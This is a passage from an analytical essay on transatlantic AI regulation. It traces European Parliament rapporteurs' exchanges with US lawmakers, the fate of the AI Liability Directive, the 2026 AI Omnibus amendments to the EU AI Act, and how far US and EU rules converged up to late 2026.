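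Its main arguments were that only large companies could afford to comply, and that strict rules for large language models might drive jobs and investment out of Europe. It also described some of Parliament's terms as "vague or undefined". Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had already objected to several of the generative AI proposals when he met Commission officials in Sweden at the end of May. Not everyone in the administration agreed, and Bloomberg also reported that some American officials had become more favourable to mandatory rules.

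The complaint about vagueness is largely justified by the final law, at least for high-risk systems. They must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Technical standards should eventually make these terms more precise, but until then a small company has to guess or pay a lawyer. The evidence on cost is less clear. The Act lets smaller businesses use simplified documentation, but according to the FII Institute, the EU itself has reported a tangible burden on AI start-ups. The think tank Bruegel, however, has argued that Europe's weakness in research goes back decades and that digital regulation is not to blame.

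### Who can be sued?

McNerney wanted to know who would compensate an injured person, and complained that the EU's approach left out questions like "who are we going to sue when there's a problem". Tudorache had talked about liability at CSIS, but he was explaining which company must comply with the Act when one firm writes the code and another adapts it.

The AI Act largely leaves that question to other laws. Kaminski and Selbst note that it gives individuals no right of redress, although national courts may allow some claims based on it. But the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, about a year before Roll Call published McNerney's criticism.

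The directive would have made it easier for victims to win a case against a company with which they had no contract. According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), the directive provided for the disclosure of evidence and for rebuttable presumptions, which a court would accept in the victim's favour unless the company disproved them. These measures would help because someone harmed by an AI system usually cannot see how it works and may be unable to prove what went wrong.

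The AI liability directive never became law. In January 2025 Axel Voss, its rapporteur in Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation began on 3 February 2025, but on 11 February the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Parliament's internal market committee, where Benifei had been rapporteur for the AI Act, considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

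The Commission made its announcement on the day that JD Vance, the US vice president, criticised European AI regulation in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, denied that American pressure was the reason for softening the rules, according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that the US may have had some influence but points out that the directive's prospects were already poor. Those poor prospects seem the more likely explanation, given the opposition inside Parliament.

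People harmed by AI in Europe can still rely on national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is in force and covers defective products. But McNerney's criticism is stronger now than when he made it, because the proposal that addressed it most directly has been withdrawn.

### Voluntary commitments and lobbying

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Tudorache called this "a good start" but told Axios that it would not be enough. He said the EU had made the mistake of thinking that a voluntary code on misinformation would be enough to deal with social media beyond data protection, and had realised six or seven years later that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". He saw the White House commitments as a stopgap because they depended on companies' "self-discipline"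 and "their own moral compass".

One failed code does not prove that every voluntary commitment will fail, and Tudorache gave no details of what went wrong with it. His distrust of self-discipline is consistent with his defense of self-assessment. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose only its reputation, but one that assesses itself under the law has a legal duty to do so properly. It must keep the documentation for ten years, and the authorities can demand to see it, along with the training data.

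Schumer was closer to Tudorache on this point than their exchange about speed suggests. He had said Congress would need to put the commitments into law. After the September forum, he said some companies would not act responsibly on their own, so it was "100 percent clear" that government had to do more.

The same issue later divided Europeans. In March 2025 Benifei was the first to sign a letter from current and former lawmakers to Virkkunen, protesting a plan to make some model tests voluntary under the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lawmakers warned of risks to elections and the economy. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the code.

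Tudorache was equally firm about lobbying. He told Axios that Parliament had consulted large and small companies, academics and civil society groups for nine months, and that Big Tech had "tried to muscle in with their own vision of the world". He said he had listened to every argument, and none had stopped the MEPs from regulating foundation models. Parliament did regulate them, but it kept them out of the high-risk category, as OpenAI and Google had lobbied it to do. It may have had its own reasons for this.

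### The senators who wanted licences

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than the EU. On 8 September 2023, five days before Schumer's remark, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. They led the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman in May. As Inside Privacy (2023) summarises it, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent body, which would run a licensing regime and could audit applicants. Developers would also have to disclose essential information about the training data, accuracy and safety of their models.

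Obernolte's description of the AI Act fits this plan better than it fits the Act. The two senators also had an answer to McNerney. Blumenthal said at a hearing on 12 September that companies should be liable when their AI violated privacy or civil rights or endangered the public, and that people should be able to sue. Hawley drew the same lesson from social media as Tudorache, telling the hearing that Congress had in effect "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world".

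Some in industry were open to licensing. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls for licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, accepted that high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing but thought that less risky applications could do with less. Smith's support doesn't necessarily show that licensing would be easy to comply with, since Microsoft could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. The State Department was making much the same objection to the European law.

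Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress passed none. The disagreement in Congress continued after the rapporteurs' visits and did not follow party lines. At a House hearing in May 2025, Republicans attacked the AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025). That September, Hawley and Blumenthal teamed up again to propose a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal safety evaluation before anyone used their systems in interstate or foreign commerce, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports.

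## What alignment did they hope for, and what came of it?

In 2022 Tudorache hoped that the EU and the US would agree on the values behind their AI rules and on the technical standards that engineers work to, but he accepted that their laws would differ. A year later he was more optimistic and predicted that American rules would end up close to Europe's. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the EU has postponed a large part of its AI Act.

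### Shared values, shared standards

At CSIS, Allen asked which aspects of AI regulation the EU and the US needed to have in common. Tudorache began with values, contrasting democracies with governments that use AI to control their citizens. He thought the first meetings of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) had already confirmed that the two sides agreed on values. He put technical standards at the other extreme. He said that what lay in between "cannot converge" because the two sides had different traditions of writing law. In his view, Europeans "rush with legislation", and Americans do not have the same impulse.

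If the EU and the US accept the same standard for measuring a hiring tool's errors, a company that sells the tool in both markets can run one set of tests and use the results for its assessment in the EU and for its defence against a discrimination claim in the US. Tudorache hoped to extend this work later to other democracies, including Japan, Australia, India and South Korea.

The plan seems sensible, but standards are hard to separate from law. Engineers can agree on how to measure a hiring tool's error rates for women and men, but deciding how large a gap is acceptable is a political question. The answer depends on the legal traditions that Tudorache thought could not converge.

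Tudorache wanted the EU's definition of AI to stay close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for a similar reason. Critics complained that the Commission's first definition came close to defining software in general. Some MEPs were happy with a broad definition because the lists of banned and high-risk uses would limit what the law covered. Others wanted a narrow one so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them. Tudorache's own argument was about foreign partners. The GDPR had influenced legislation around the world, an influence known as the Brussels effect. He said the EU had to look at this effect differently with AI, and that the Act needed to start closer to its partners' thinking if it was to inspire them.

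He got what he wanted on the definition of AI. Article 3 of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD's definition, which its members revised in November 2023, a month before the political deal on the Act, is almost the same. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt in a separate sentence, as ways in which systems vary. Congress had already used wording similar to the OECD's earlier definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. This is probably the most complete alignment the two sides achieved, though a definition imposes no duties.

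### The TTC and the code of conduct

The TTC was the main forum for work on standards. In 2022 it published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. Csernatoni (2023), in *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*, welcomed the roadmap's aspirational language but thought it crucial that the two sides also align on technical questions and global standards. In May 2023 the TTC launched three expert groups: one on standards, one on the terms needed to assess AI risks, and one to monitor existing and emerging risks.

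By then generative AI was spreading much faster than anyone could write standards. According to the law firm Covington (2023), Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president for digital strategy, announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies at the end of the May meeting. It would cover risk audits and transparency, among other things. The EU and the US would propose it jointly to the G7 group of large economies and encourage companies to sign up. The code was meant to fill the gap until the AI Act applied, which nobody expected before 2026.

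The G7 published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. According to the German Marshall Fund, the MEPs who toured Washington in March 2024 hoped the EU-US Trade and Technology Council would turn technical discussion into policy. The council's meeting in Leuven the following month appears to have been its last.

### The call for a summit

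The rapporteurs also wanted Parliament and Congress to have a role. In April 2023 they and ten other MEPs published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The signatories came from five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, and all had a formal role in Parliament's work on the Act. They were responding to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. More than 26,000 people had signed that letter, according to TNW's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*.

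The MEPs agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, but they did not endorse a pause and found some of the institute's statements alarmist. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems. The TTC was to draw up the agenda. The MEPs called the involvement of Parliament and Congress "critical for transposing governing principles into regulation". They also asked other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint.

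Biden and von der Leyen did not convene the summit. The British government held one on AI safety that November, which the US, the EU and China all attended, but it is unclear whether the letter contributed to it. The signatories had more success with the one promise they could act on themselves, which was to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. Parliament adopted such rules two months after the letter.

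The idea of a global agreement has outlasted the TTC. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that when Parliament debated it in October 2026, two of the letter's signatories proposed going well beyond preliminary principles. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would build on the Hiroshima process and bind both the US and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market.

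### Biden's order on AI

In March 2024, the closest American counterpart to the AI Act was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Some US officials told the visiting MEPs that it would be hard to undo. The German Marshall Fund's account of the tour suggests two reasons the order might be "stickier" than expected. The order had created a chief AI officer in each federal agency, and employment protections might make those posts difficult to abolish. Some sections, such as the guidelines on the government's own use of AI, also had bipartisan support.

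Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The officials had a point about the government's own use of AI, because the White House budget office told agencies that April to keep or appoint chief AI officers. But the revocation ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. A visiting MEP would have cared more about that requirement, since it was the part of the order most like the AI Act.

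### "Not very different"

Tudorache told Axios during the September 2023 trip, in the same interview in which he answered Schumer, that the American result "will not be very different from ours", although it might be "more sectoral". In March 2024 the Washington Post columnist Josh Tyrangiel reported Tudorache's advice that Washington should draw on Europe's work. According to Romania Insider, the column also argued that American authorities would probably copy much of the European approach.

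This claim was bolder than his 2022 scheme. He had said then that the laws could not converge, and now he expected their results to be close. The two views are compatible if different legal forms can lead to similar obligations, but the second assumes that Congress would create some obligations. He gave no date beyond "sooner or later", so the forecast could still come true.

The alignment the rapporteurs hoped for has not happened so far. By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or support the industry, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might not come quickly.

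One of the most ambitious proposals came from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had compared the AI Act to a permission slip. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

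If Congress required those audits, the US would move closer to the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The audits would not by themselves help job applicants whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly, the kind of people the Act's high-risk rules are mainly meant to protect. They also differ from the sectoral approach Tudorache expected, because they depend on who develops a model, not on which industry uses it.

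The MEPs had seen in 2024 that agreement in Washington does not necessarily lead to a law. Almost every US official they met mentioned the need for federal privacy rules, although no promising bill existed at the time. Two senior lawmakers published a draft privacy law that April, but Congress did not pass it.

In 2026 the Trump administration relied on executive orders and voluntary commitments from companies instead of a general AI law. A later president can cancel the orders as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. Tudorache had regarded such voluntary commitments as a stopgap in 2023.

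Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which made the forecast more likely to come true. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of American AI rules. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto.

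### Europe changes its own law

Meanwhile, the EU was changing the law that Tudorache had expected the Americans to move toward. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

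A main reason for the delay was that many of the EU's technical standards were still unfinished, four years after Tudorache had picked standards as the area where the EU and the US could work together.

American pressure may have played some part. When Fortune asked Benifei in March 2025 about the weakening of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, he said there was pressure from the US, but that it would be naive to try to satisfy the Trump administration by giving way because "it would never be enough". The Omnibus has a broader explanation, though. The Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, in fields from agriculture to defence, after EU leaders asked for simpler laws, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American complaints about AI are unlikely to explain the simplification of farming rules.

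The Omnibus also moved the Act somewhat closer to sector-by-sector regulation. The full high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. In other sectors, the Commission can limit the Act where the sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

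This change gives Tudorache part of the filter for industrial AI that he wanted in 2022. The rust detector that he and Allen discussed would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if a factory used it only to reduce waste. Some of the convergence since 2023 has therefore come from the EU, which has moved a little towards the sector-by-sector approach that Obernolte recommends.

The Omnibus is only partly a retreat. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a response to a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. It also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over systems from companies that supply general-purpose models, which brings enforcement closer to the centralised model that Tudorache preferred. White & Case's lawyers think the later deadlines give businesses more time but do not materially reduce the work.

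The majority in Parliament has become less solid, however. MEPs approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, compared with only 49 abstentions on the Act itself in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In the October 2026 debate, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had helped lead the work on the Omnibus, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. Soares reports that most speakers still favoured international cooperation, including with the US, but by late 2026 American officials would have heard at least two different views of what Europe wanted from AI regulation.

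### How much did they talk about AI after 2024?

Parliament's first documented visit after Trump's return went badly, at least in public. Seven members of the internal market committee visited Washington from 24 to 28 February 2025, two weeks after Vice President Vance had attacked European tech regulation in Paris. They met members of Congress, White House science officials and the State Department. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired the committee, said afterwards that they had "witnessed aggressive communication by US lawmakers and the Trump administration", according to Eunews.

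Kroet reports in *EU lawmakers claim US visit helped smooth differences on tech regulation* that the committee also called the meetings constructive and said it had cleared up some misunderstandings about EU laws. Cavazzini thought the attacks reflected the views of Silicon Valley's giants, not of most people with a stake in the matter. A few days of meetings can't really establish that, and she had a motive to believe it, since it suggested that Europe could keep its rules without losing American goodwill.

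The delegation discussed digital policy in general, especially competition and platform rules. AI also came up, and Cavazzini called it "very worrisome" that the US had removed all of its AI safeguards. This was an exaggeration, because anti-discrimination laws and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework were still in place.

Benifei's own visits as chair of the delegation for relations with the US were mostly about subjects other than AI. In April 2025 he led four other MEPs to Washington just after Trump had announced sweeping tariffs. The European Parliament expected the talks to focus on Ukraine, trade, NATO and China, and its notice of the visit did not mention AI. The European Parliament's *Delegation visit to Washington D.C. to meet Congress Members and stakeholders* (2026) did not mention AI either. It described a two-day trip in March 2026 with an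 agenda that included Ukraine, the Middle East, trade and critical raw materials. AI may have come up on either trip, but Parliament did not consider it important enough to list.

The April visit also helped prepare for the next meeting of the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, the regular forum for MEPs and members of Congress. Eleven MEPs and seven members of the House met in Warsaw that June, in a meeting chaired by Benifei and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The European Parliament (2026) describes this as the forum's 90th meeting, so the forum has lasted far longer than the TTC. But its members can only talk to one another and take ideas back to their legislatures. Parliament's short account of the meeting mentions "major issues" but not AI specifically.

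AI was much more prominent when Benifei visited in September 2025, though the known events were for businesses and academics. On 17 September he and members of the civil liberties committee spoke to companies at the Meridian International Center, a Washington diplomacy non-profit. The next day George Washington University held a private roundtable with him. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Private Roundtable with MEP Brando Benifei* (2025) advertised the event and mentioned his role as rapporteur for the AI Act.

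A main point of the first event was that uneven application of the AI Act across EU countries was creating uncertainty for companies, according to Meridian International Center's *Advancing Transatlantic Digital Cooperation* (2025). Companies did not yet have common rules across the Atlantic and were still asking for them within Europe. Tudorache had warned about uneven application three years earlier, when he argued against leaving enforcement to 27 national regulators.

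The clearest case of MEPs discussing AI with Congress in these years came in July 2026, when Benifei and Sandro Gozi, a French liberal, led members of the constitutional affairs committee to Washington and New York. In Washington they met Virginia Foxx, who chaired the House Rules Committee, along with other lawmakers, judges and officials. They discussed AI governance and the division of power between the federal government and the states, according to Italian Network's *EURODEPUTATI COMMISSIONE AFFARI COSTITUZIONALI IN MISSIONE NEGLI USA* (2026). AI was still probably the secondary topic in Washington, because the European Parliament's advance notice, *MEPs to look into federal devolution of powers in the US* (2026), linked the American part of the trip to federalism and the United Nations part to AI.

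Gozi said the Washington talks confirmed that the US and Europe were moving closer on AI governance, safety and security. This is close to what Tudorache predicted in 2023, but Gozi gave no examples, and Congress had passed nothing to support the claim. The discussions at the United Nations showed how differently the US, China and the EU approached AI. Benifei acknowledged there that the conditions for a global treaty on AI did not yet exist.

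After the midterms, Benifei said Europe was ready to relaunch dialogue with the new Congress, according to the European Parliament (2026). Parliament's summary of his statement does not mention AI.
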